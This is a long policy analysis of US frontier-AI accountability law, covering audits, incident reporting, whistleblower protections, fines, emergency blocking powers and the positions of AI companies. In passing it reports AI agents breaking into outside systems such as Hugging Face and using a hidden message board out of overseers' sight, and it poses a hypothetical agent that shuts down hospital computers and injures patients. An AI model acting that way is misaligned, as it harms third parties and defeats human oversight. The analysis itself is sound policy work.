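From 2028, each large developer in Illinois will have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the rules on safety frameworks. The auditor must have experience of frontier model safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, with support from both parties, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

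The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and make no copies or notes. In the report, the auditor must explain any material departure from the rules and assess whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough authority. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

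An auditor who finds a serious breach can recommend changes but cannot order them. Illinois's attorney general can sue, but may not have seen the full report. The company sends the state a redacted copy, and no state body has an explicit right to the original, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out. Giving the attorney general that right would be a simple fix. A more basic problem is that auditors judge the company against its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year.

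Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assemblywoman who wrote California's AB 1405, argues that industry should not "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. In Illinois, developers will still choose and pay their own auditors. Only a handful of large frontier developers exist, so an auditor that loses one client may struggle to find another, and a developer that dislikes a critical report can hire a different auditor the following year. The ban on fees that depend on the result does not prevent this. Latham & Watkins also expect a shortage of qualified auditors, because accountants may not understand AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or financial independence.

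California regulates AI auditors but does not require developers to hire them. Under AB 1405, auditors will have to register with the state and keep their reports for ten years. They may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the company for what is being audited. SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for "independent verification organisations". According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, under one of the laws an audit can help reduce a company's liability for harm, which gives developers some reason to pay for one. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law does not.

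A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would combine the two states' approaches. DLA Piper reports that it would require large developers to hire verification organisations that the federal government licenses and oversees. A bad auditor could then lose its licence, but a developer could still look for the most lenient licensed auditor. To remove that choice, a regulator would have to assign the auditor and pay it from a levy on the industry.

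### Evaluators inside the company

A yearly audit might find weak monitoring, but it is unlikely to catch a five-day attack like the one on Hugging Face. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer all year, would have a better chance. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit them, but no law requires either company to keep that promise. California may go further. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order that raises the possibility of placing independent verification organisations on site at frontier companies, Mondaq reports. The order also convened experts to recommend ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws.

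An evaluator with an employee's access could read internal logs and ask about warnings such as those an OpenAI team noticed in May. But under a voluntary arrangement, the developer can restrict or end that access. The evaluator can object and, if the contract allows, go public. Evaluators who share an office with the staff they assess may also become reluctant to report them. One remedy is to follow bank supervision, the comparison that Rosenbacke and colleagues use. A public authority would employ the evaluators, move them between companies, and have the power to act on what they found. This would cost much more than a yearly audit, and it would put government staff close to valuable trade secrets.

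### Incident reporting

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law counts four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
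- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Most of the break-ins of 2026 probably fall outside this list. The attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare breach caused no known injuries and fell far below the catastrophic threshold. The deception category might cover some of the agents' behaviour, but a developer could dispute whether an agent that bypasses a control has deceived anyone, and whether the episode made a catastrophe more likely. The gap is partly deliberate. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm.

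New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe it has occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15 days, and only for incidents that had definitely taken place, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), but legislators persuaded her to accept the stricter rule. A developer therefore can't delay reporting until it finishes investigating, which was roughly OpenAI's excuse for its 29-day delay in the Medicare case. But New York copied California's four categories, so its faster deadline would probably not have applied to the Medicare breach either.

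Oversight before harm would require rules that cover dangerous failures even when nobody gets hurt. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, wants developers to report loss of control over autonomous agents and failures of critical safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The European code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets a five-day deadline for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach. Either rule would plausibly have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

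A broader definition would produce many more reports for officials to read. SB 53 gives this work to an office whose main job is responding to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The office must review every report from a developer, but the law does not charge developers to pay for specialists. New York's law creates a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services and divides the cost among large developers. That office can write new rules, including rules on what companies must disclose after an incident. But it has no express power to inspect a developer or test a model, so it would depend heavily on what companies told it.

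### Whistleblowers

Sometimes only a developer's own staff know about a danger. SB 53 bars a company from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and normally share the reports with directors each quarter.

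An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once they prove that their report contributed to it, the company has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated them the same way anyway. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay the employee's legal fees. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that this right to sue is unusual in laws that otherwise leave enforcement to the attorney general.

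The protection covers only employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If an engineer on another team had noticed OpenAI's agents using their improvised message board in May, that engineer would have had to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports of lawbreaking, and an agent's use of a message board may not break any law. Even a covered employee would have needed reasonable cause to connect the message board with a catastrophe. Protecting all staff, and reports of less extreme dangers, would remove most of these doubts about who and what is covered. DLA Piper notes that Illinois adopted protections like California's, but New York's RAISE Act has none. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and won a seat in Congress in November, wants federal protection for AI whistleblowers.

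### The hospital case in New York

Suppose the hospital in the earlier example is in New York, and the agent shuts down the hospital's computers on Monday 1 March 2027, two months after the RAISE Act takes effect. The Act applies only to frontier developers, so the business that ran the agent has no duty under it to report the shutdown. The developer first learns of the shutdown at noon on Thursday 4 March, when the business sends it the agent's logs and says that patients were injured.

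The developer must first decide whether this is a critical safety incident. The patients' injuries help meet the test, but the Act does not define "loss of control". The developer might argue that the business had control throughout but gave its agent too many permissions. If the facts support a reasonable belief that someone lost control of the model, the developer has until noon on Sunday 7 March to report. If patients are still in imminent danger, it must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, by noon on Friday.

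The report can be brief. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The state office must review it and may pass it to the attorney general. The hospital can send its own report, but the office does not have to review it.

If the developer reports on 18 March, 11 days late, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. (In California, the same report would have been one day early.) If the developer had also promised in its framework to monitor agents for break-ins and failed to, that would be another violation. A court might treat it as a subsequent violation, which carries a maximum penalty of $3 million, so the state could win at most $4 million.

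If the developer had reported on time and kept to its framework, it would owe no penalty under the Act, however many patients the shutdown injured. The patients would receive no part of any penalty. The Act gives them no right to sue, but it doesn't stop them from bringing an ordinary negligence or product liability claim. They could not get the developer's report through a public records request, and the yearly summaries that the office must publish from 2028 will not name companies.

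### Fines

A $1 million fine is tiny for a leading developer. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. At that rate, $1 million is about 0.0015 per cent of a year's revenue, or about eight minutes' worth. The AI Act's maximum fine of 3 per cent would be $1.95 billion.

The second figure uses annualised revenue, or a run rate, which projects a recent month or quarter over a full year and which nobody has audited. The AI Act uses worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, which can be much lower for a fast-growing company. A developer whose turnover was $10 billion last year would face a maximum fine of $300 million, even if its current run rate was $65 billion. That would still be far larger than the state fines.

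The state penalties were larger in earlier drafts. California's maximum was originally $10 million. New York's legislature first passed fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations, according to Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act*. Even $30 million would be less than 0.05 per cent of $65 billion. The Great American AI Act would allow fines of up to $1 million a day, Roll Call reports. A violation that lasted a year could cost up to $365 million.

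A company may obey a law with small fines because it does not want its name in a lawsuit, or because a violation would help people who sue it for damages. But larger fines, like larger damages, could discourage a company from looking for incidents. In New York, the reporting period starts when the company learns certain facts, so a developer that does not monitor its agents may never have to report. The state laws address this only indirectly, by requiring a company to describe in its framework how it identifies incidents. Directly requiring companies to monitor agents and keep logs would work better. Lower penalties for companies that report promptly, which Australia is planning, would also help.

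### Power to stop a model

No state official can use these three laws to stop a model's release. New York and Illinois bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement only identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the state does not judge whether the model is safe. In New York, the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs.

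The European Commission can require a developer to restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. These measures work best when the developer runs the model on its own servers and can switch it off. If the developer has published the weights, people who have downloaded them can keep using their copies.

In the United States, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would give a similar power to the secretary of commerce. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, introduced it in June 2026, and it has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Developers would have to report incidents, submit to independent audits and assess safety continually. According to Crowell & Moring, the secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Including development and internal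 use matters because a power limited to releases would not have covered the agents in OpenAI's tests.

But the secretary would need to know about the danger in time. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. An emergency order could not have prevented that attack unless someone in the company had noticed the earlier signs and told the government what they meant. The word "imminent" makes it harder to act in time, because the clearest evidence that a catastrophe is close may appear only when little time remains, and a developer could challenge an earlier order. Embedded evaluators and a broad reporting duty would therefore make an emergency power much more useful.

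Lori Trahan, who worked on the bill with Obernolte, was rewriting it in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would widen incident reporting and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Auditors would then examine work done long before release. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

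Senate negotiators have discussed acting before a danger becomes imminent. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report in September on a draft by the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Under the draft, developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have.

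They were also divided over who would run the safety tests. If developers ran them, the government could block a model only on the basis of the company's own results. Klobuchar insists that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. That would require a well-staffed testing agency, and a judge hearing a company's challenge would have to decide whether the agency's tests justified the delay. The government might wrongly block a model and set its developer back months against a rival, or allow a dangerous model that would be impossible to recall once its weights were published.

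Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, plans to push a narrower bill that would make companies maintain a way to shut down their AI systems. The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown if a system caused certain catastrophic incidents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar instead propose pausing advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.

None of these bills is close to becoming law, and Thune and Cruz lose control of the Senate's agenda in January. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on which ideas to adopt, or on whether federal rules should override the states'. Unless Congress or another state acts sooner, the first compulsory audits of American frontier developers will begin in Illinois in 2028.

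## Which rules do the AI companies support or oppose?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have each accepted some outside check on their models. They disagree more about who should pay after a disaster, whether a government should be able to stop a model, and whether states may go further than Congress.

The table lists positions the companies have taken in dated testimony, letters, bills and pledges. "The accord" is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge of 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls and an outside auditor. "The European code" is the voluntary code of practice under the AI Act. A company may have a position even where its cell is blank.

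| Company | Liability | Audits | Incident reporting | Blocking powers | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Backed a shield against claims for mass harm (Illinois SB 3444, April 2026) | Called for independent audits (Senate testimony, May 2023); signed the accord | Signed the European code (2025) | For licensing (Senate testimony, May 2023); against government approval before release (Senate testimony, May 2025) | For (White House submission, March 2025) |
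| Anthropic | Against the Illinois shield (April 2026); against immunity for companies that follow federal rules (framework, June 2026) | For (framework, June 2026); signed the accord | For (framework, June 2026); signed the European code (2025) | For, through a court (draft bill, October 2026) | Only with a strong federal law (framework, June 2026); federal law as a minimum (essay, November 2026) |
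| Google | Against making developers answer for misuse by others (White House submission, March 2025) | Signed the accord | Signed the European code (2025) | | For (White House submission, March 2025) |
| Meta | Against the liability in California's SB 1047 (letter, 2024) | Signed the accord | Refused to sign the European code (July 2025) | | |
| Microsoft | | Signed the European code, which asks for outside evaluation in many cases (2025) | Signed the European code (2025) | For licensing (policy paper, May 2023) | |
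| xAI | Its owner, Elon Musk, supported SB 1047 in a personal post (August 2024) | Signed the accord | Signed the European code's safety chapter (2025) | | |

Some of these positions commit the companies to little. The accord has no legal force, and the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents in Europe whether or not they sign the code. A company's position on liability or blocking powers is better evidence of what it will accept, because those rules could cost it billions of dollars or take a product off the market.

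### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The fight over SB 1047, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, centred on liability and enforcement. The bill would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more, to keep the ability to shut a model down, and to hire an auditor every year. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $50 million for a model that took $500 million of computing. The maximum penalty under SB 53, which California passed a year later, is $1 million.

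OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter that August, arguing that Congress should regulate frontier AI and that state rules could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Google also objected. Meta, which publishes the weights of some of its models, complained that the bill would make it liable for what other people did with them.

Anthropic first asked Wiener to limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. It suggested that, if a catastrophe happened, a court should instead consider the quality of the company's safety plan when deciding whether the company had been careful enough. Lawmakers made many of the changes Anthropic wanted, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, saying that it regulated models by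 their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

SB 53 dropped the duty of care, the compulsory audits and the shutdown requirement. In September 2025 Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse it, according to KQED. The month before, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European code or a testing agreement with the federal government.

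Anthropic has since moved towards stricter rules, and OpenAI away from them. In 2024 Anthropic preferred consequences after harm to enforcement before it, but by June 2026 it was asking for compulsory outside evaluation and some way to block dangerous models. OpenAI's Altman told senators in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke those licences. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. OpenAI also asked the White House in March 2025 to override state rules on frontier models. Anthropic's Amodei opposed a blunter version of that idea, a ten-year freeze on state regulation, in a June 2025 article that urged Congress to pass transparency rules instead, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports.

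### OpenAI and the Illinois liability shield

Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 in the Illinois Senate on 4 February 2026, according to PPC Land. A frontier developer that met the bill's conditions would not be liable for "critical harms", such as an event that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or causes at least $1 billion in property damage. The developer would be protected even if its model had helped someone make or use a biological or nuclear weapon.

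Tolomia (2026) reports in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that the bill would protect a developer only if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports.

The first condition would protect a developer that was merely careless. Suppose a developer leaves out a $1 million monitoring system that any careful company would have used, and one of its agents causes a power failure that kills 150 people. The developer was negligent, but the families would recover nothing from it unless they could show that it had consciously ignored a serious risk. If the power failure had killed 99 people, injured nobody else, and done less than $1 billion of damage, the shield would not apply and the families could sue for negligence as usual. So the victims of the larger disaster would have a weaker claim. The Future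 of Life Institute's model bill also starts at 100 deaths, but it makes the developer pay for harm on that scale without any proof of carelessness.

The second condition would probably add little to a leading developer's costs, since SB 53 already makes large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. Neither condition requires anyone outside the company to judge whether its precautions are effective.

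WIRED first reported OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill in April 2026. OpenAI told the magazine that the bill focused on reducing the most serious risks while still letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology, and that such bills would help avoid a patchwork of state rules and move the country towards national standards. Consistency between states is a reason for Illinois to copy California's reporting rules, but it does not explain why Illinois should also change who pays for a disaster.

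A stronger argument for a liability shield is that a true catastrophe would bankrupt the developer anyway, so victims would lose little by giving up their claims. That may be right for $1 trillion of harm, but it is wrong for $1 billion, which a company of OpenAI's size could pay. Victims would lose the most in disasters large enough to qualify for the shield but small enough for the developer to afford.

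Anthropic opposed the bill within days. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told Fortune that transparency legislation should not "provide a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". He exaggerated slightly, because a reckless developer would still be liable, but recklessness is hard to prove against a company whose safety reports are in order. PPC Land describes OpenAI's endorsement of the bill as a change of strategy, since the company had mostly fought restrictive bills and was now supporting one that critics found unusually permissive.

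SB 3444 had reached the Senate's committee on AI and social media by mid-February. The law on frontier developers that Illinois enacted in 2026 came from a different bill, SB 315.

In September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. This was a real change from 2025, when it asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government. The new position is still consistent with the company's support for SB 3444, because a developer can want both binding rules to prevent harm and protection from lawsuits if harm occurs, and a national law could provide both. The test of OpenAI's position will be whether it accepts a federal bill that allows lawsuits even against companies that have followed every rule.

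### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) states that following federal rules should not give a company immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption that it is not liable under state law. It says Congress should override state law only if it enacts a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and then only for the specific functions that regime covers, such as testing for catastrophic risk. Anthropic's summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls for preemption to be "surgical" and leaves child safety and consumer protection to the states.

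The framework would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending. They would have to publish a risk report every six months, and an outside evaluator would publish whether it agreed with the company's conclusions. Fines would increase with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue.

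Anthropic was less definite about stopping a model, and its framework lists options without recommending any. An agency might bar a company from releasing more models until it corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse of these powers, the agency might have to go to court to use them. In an emergency, a restriction could take effect first and lapse if a court did not uphold it.

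### The draft AEGIS Act

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act, that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthropic told Reuters that the draft represented the proposals in its framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft was weaker than the framework on several points.

| Subject | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
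|---|---|---|
| When the government could block a model | Several options, including a finding of "significant risk" of catastrophic harm | A foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage |
| Who could block it | An agency, possibly only through a court | One federal court in Washington, at the request of the Department of Commerce |
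| Who evaluates the developer | Independent evaluators; options include licensing, a common fund to pay them and random assignment | Evaluators who register with the Department of Commerce; the developer may pay them if the fee does not depend on the result |
| State law | Stays in force unless the federal regime is at least as strong as the framework | Federal law overrides state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
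| Liability | Compliance gives no immunity | State common-law liability stays in force |

Under the draft, the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Department of Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. To halt the model, the department would have to persuade a judge of the District Court for the District of Columbia. No other federal department, agency or official could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that none of the incidents the companies have disclosed came near the threshold.

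In the hospital case, a few hours without computers would not meet it either. The patients could still sue the developer for negligence. But the federal reporting rule would probably override the New York law that required the developer to report the shutdown within 72 hours.

### The objections and Anthropic's reply

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said he was "viscerally angry" when he read the draft and concluded that it would leave the country less protected than existing law does. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces Calvin's argument in his AI newsletter post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

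Calvin's main objection was to the combination of two provisions. One appeared to stop states from enforcing any law or court order that suspended a model's development, release or internal use, which would leave only the federal government with that power. The other made the federal power very hard to use. The head of the agency would have to show in detail why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not have to defer to that conclusion. The judge would also have to consider the harm that a suspension would do to the developer, but would have no equivalent duty to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

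Mowshowitz's newsletter also relays a report that eight states suing OpenAI want courts to prohibit further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. If Calvin has read the draft correctly, a state could win such a case but be unable to enforce the order.

Mowshowitz also objected to the timing. Anthropic was circulating the draft when Democrats looked likely to take at least the House, so a Republican Congress had one last chance to override state laws before January. He thought the company was offering to give up the important state laws in exchange for some transparency and little enforcement. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly, said the draft failed the test Anthropic set in June, because it was weaker than the framework and, in places, than the state laws it would replace.

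Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was more favourable, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and giving Anthropic credit for proposing a bill at all. He thought its provisions for keeping evaluators at work continuously and giving them information were better than those in the FRONTIER Act, the House bill. But he considered it weaker than that bill on emergency powers and on the government's ability to write new rules. He also criticised the draft for not requiring evaluators to be licensed, since they might otherwise compete to offer developers the cheapest and least demanding audits.

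Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied in a statement that Mowshowitz reprinted with comments. Cimino said the draft was meant to start a discussion and left out some things the company would like in law. He stressed that it preserved state common-law liability and state powers over child protection and whistleblowing, and that unclear language would favour the states. He said Anthropic would rewrite the preemption clause to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

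The draft preserves common-law liability, which is a significant concession and distinguishes it from SB 3444. An injured person could sue for negligence even if the developer had followed the federal rules. This does not fully address Calvin's concern, which was about losing orders to stop a model rather than losing compensation. Cimino's wording is also narrower than the framework's, which protected claims under state statutes as well as common law. California's later case against OpenAI relies partly on a statute, the Unfair Competition Law.

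Cimino argued that a power to block a model could be abused and that courts should apply "a meaningful standard", though not one so high that nobody could use the power. He compared the procedure to emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that American workplace safety law lets a judge issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He also thought ordinary hazards were the wrong comparison, because a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He therefore wanted the government to be able to stop the model first and argue in court afterwards.

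Cimino and Mowshowitz also disagreed about the threshold, which Cimino said came straight from California law. Mowshowitz claimed that the attack on Hugging Face would not have triggered anything in the draft. He was right about the blocking power, but according to Cimino, the draft would require a report whenever a model broke containment and got into outside systems, which describes that attack well. The draft would also let a court halt a developer's internal use of a model, which Mowshowitz welcomed. It went further than SB 53 on both reporting and internal use.

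Amodei has since moved away from the draft's position on state law. In an essay of 30 November, he asked for federal rules that set a minimum and let states be stricter, and said companies should remain liable in tort even when they comply, as the Greek business site InfoCom reported in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic has not published a bill containing these proposals.

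### Unlimited damages or predictable costs

A frontier developer can budget for testing, audits and reports, but not for a jury award after a disaster, which might exceed everything it owns. A company that wanted only to protect its profits would therefore resist liability and accept oversight, especially if accepting oversight reduced its liability.

OpenAI's record fits this prediction well. It supported a state bill that would have protected it from lawsuits in return for publishing reports, and then asked for national safety rules. Google's 2025 submission to the White House also fits, since it argued that a developer often cannot see or control what its customers do with a model. Meta fits only half of the prediction. It opposed liability under SB 1047 but also refused the European code, which would have given it a fairly predictable way to show that it was complying with the law.

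Anthropic is an exception. It opposed the Illinois shield and ruled out a safe harbour in its framework, and even the draft that angered its critics would not have blocked ordinary lawsuits. This position may still cost Anthropic less than it appears to, because negligence is hard to prove against a frontier developer and the framework does not ask for anything that would make it easier, such as strict liability or a presumption in favour of victims. A company that expects to be more careful than its rivals also has less to fear from a rule that punishes carelessness. Support for strict liability would be stronger evidence that Anthropic accepts the full cost of its accidents.

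### A single national rule

Complying with one federal law costs less than complying with fifty state laws, and a company that sells the same model everywhere has to meet the strictest state's requirements. A company that wants to reduce these costs would therefore support preemption, in which federal law replaces state laws. If cost were its only motive, it would accept even a weak federal law that did this.

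In March 2025, OpenAI and Google asked for federal preemption of state AI laws, when no federal law existed to replace them. Anthropic's position is less clear. Amodei opposed the proposed ten-year freeze on state rules, which suggests that uniformity was not the company's main concern. The draft AEGIS Act suggests the opposite, because it would have overridden state laws without meeting the condition that Anthropic had set for doing so four months earlier.

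Amodei's November position would let any state add its own requirements, giving up uniform rules altogether. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz notes that Amodei opposes broad preemption. But the election had already given Democrats both houses of the next Congress, and they have mostly resisted overriding state safeguards, so Amodei was giving up something he had little chance of getting. A better test of his position will come if Congress offers Anthropic a moderate federal law in return for ending stricter state rules.

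### Rules that burden smaller rivals

Safety rules have fixed costs. If compliance cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $65 billion in revenue would spend about 0.015 per cent of it, and a company with $500 million would spend 2 per cent. Large developers might therefore want rules to hold back smaller ones, which economists call regulatory capture.

David Sacks has accused Anthropic of this since October 2025. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which is sympathetic to Sacks, quotes his attack on a proposed body that would test AI models before release and be based on the private regulator of American stockbrokers. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and said that both Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported it. Sacks was attacking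 the plan, so his remark is weak evidence of Google's official position.

Anthropic's framework exempts any company that earns less than $500 million a year from AI and spends less than $1 billion on research, so a start-up with ten employees would have no new duties. The rules would apply to OpenAI, Google, Meta and others that can afford to comply. These high thresholds count against the charge that Anthropic wants to burden small rivals. The charge is more plausible for a company about to cross the threshold, or if a shortage of approved evaluators left newer developers waiting for a test while a larger rival had already booked one.

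Meta opposed SB 1047 and refused to sign the European code, although it can afford compliance as easily as any company. This doesn't fit the capture theory, which also predicts that the richest companies will be the most enthusiastic about regulation. Meta's practice of publishing model weights explains its opposition better than its size does. A developer can't recall a model once its weights are published, so it has more to lose from liability and from any order to withdraw the model.

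### Binding competitors to costs already paid

A company that already pays for testing and evaluators is at a financial disadvantage to rivals that don't, so it gains from a law that makes everyone pay. A company with this motive would support rules close to its current practice and be less enthusiastic about rules that require something new.

Anthropic said in its statement on complying with SB 53, published before the law took effect, that responsible developers already followed the required practices and that legislation would stop companies from quietly abandoning them as competition increased. This benefits Anthropic commercially, but it is also a sound reason for the law, because a voluntary promise is less reliable if keeping it means losing customers to a company that made none.

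OpenAI has a similar reason to want common rules. It paused training in September while competitors could carry on. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposed shared safety standards for the industry.

Some of Anthropic's recent requests go beyond what it already does. Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors, while Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days. A company that only wanted to impose its own limits on others would have asked for 14 days. Anthropic may be willing to accept a much longer delay if its rivals have to accept it too, or it may not expect Congress to pass the rule.

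### Stock-market listings

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. It had repeatedly warned investors that it would need to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to *Anthropic* (2026), a report in the Greek financial publication Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Investors dislike losses they cannot estimate, and the loss from a government order to switch off a company's best product is especially hard to estimate. A company preparing to list is therefore likely to resist open-ended liability and sudden shutdowns.

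The draft AEGIS Act fits the second half of that prediction. Anthropic wrote it in the months before the listing, and it made a shutdown very difficult to obtain. It did not limit open-ended liability, although a company thinking mainly of its investors would have tried to include such a limit.

On 30 November, within weeks of Anthropic's stock market listing, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The shares rose 5 per cent that day. They had been volatile since the listing, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, but they did not punish the company for it.

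Being publicly traded also cannot explain the differences between the other companies. Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company have all been publicly traded for many years, but Google and Microsoft signed the European code and Meta refused.

### Sincere concern about the risk

Amodei and Altman have both said for years that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous. If a company sincerely believes this, it should support rules that would bind it, including at least some that would cost it money. It should want somebody to be able to stop a dangerous model, including its own. It should also keep its position when a weaker one would be easier to win support for.

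Parts of Anthropic's record meet this standard, but the draft bill does not. Anthropic opposed a liability shield that would have protected it, asked for fines that rise with revenue, and delayed its own training. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill reads as though business interests had won out over safety, and that a weak federal law could forestall a stronger one. A report about a Senate bill on advanced AI raises similar doubts. According to Newsquawk, which relayed the report from the news outlet Punchbowl, disagreements with Anthropic put that bill on hold. The disagreements may have been about safety, about the government's power over the company, or both.

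Anthropic's defenders explain the high bar on shutdowns by pointing to the Trump administration, which banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock points out that emergency powers are the easiest for a president to turn against an AI company he dislikes. A company could sincerely worry both about a catastrophe and about an official using the threat of one as a pretext.

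This explains the judge, and perhaps why other federal agencies are barred from acting, but not why the states lose the same power. A president who wanted to punish Anthropic could not have used a California court to do so, and a state court would have been a useful safeguard if a friendly administration refused to act against a dangerous model. The clause makes more sense as protection for the company's business. Within days of the leak, Anthropic agreed to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*), and the new wording will show whether the clause was a drafting mistake.

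OpenAI's record is harder to reconcile with sincere concern. A company that feared a catastrophe could reasonably prefer federal rules to state ones, but it would have little reason to support a bill that reduced its own responsibility for mass deaths without requiring new precautions. OpenAI's support for mandatory rules since September 2026 is more consistent with its warnings. However, the change came after its agents had broken into other people's computers and while it faced a Senate investigation and possible lawsuits, so either fear of the technology or fear of the public would explain it.

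## Who else opposes accountability rules, and on what grounds?

The Trump administration is the most powerful opponent of state rules on frontier AI. Trade associations, venture capital firms and political committees also oppose these rules, and most are asking Congress to override state law. They usually argue that someone other than the developer should pay for harm, or that the courts can handle claims without new rules. Few say that a developer should never pay.

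### The White House

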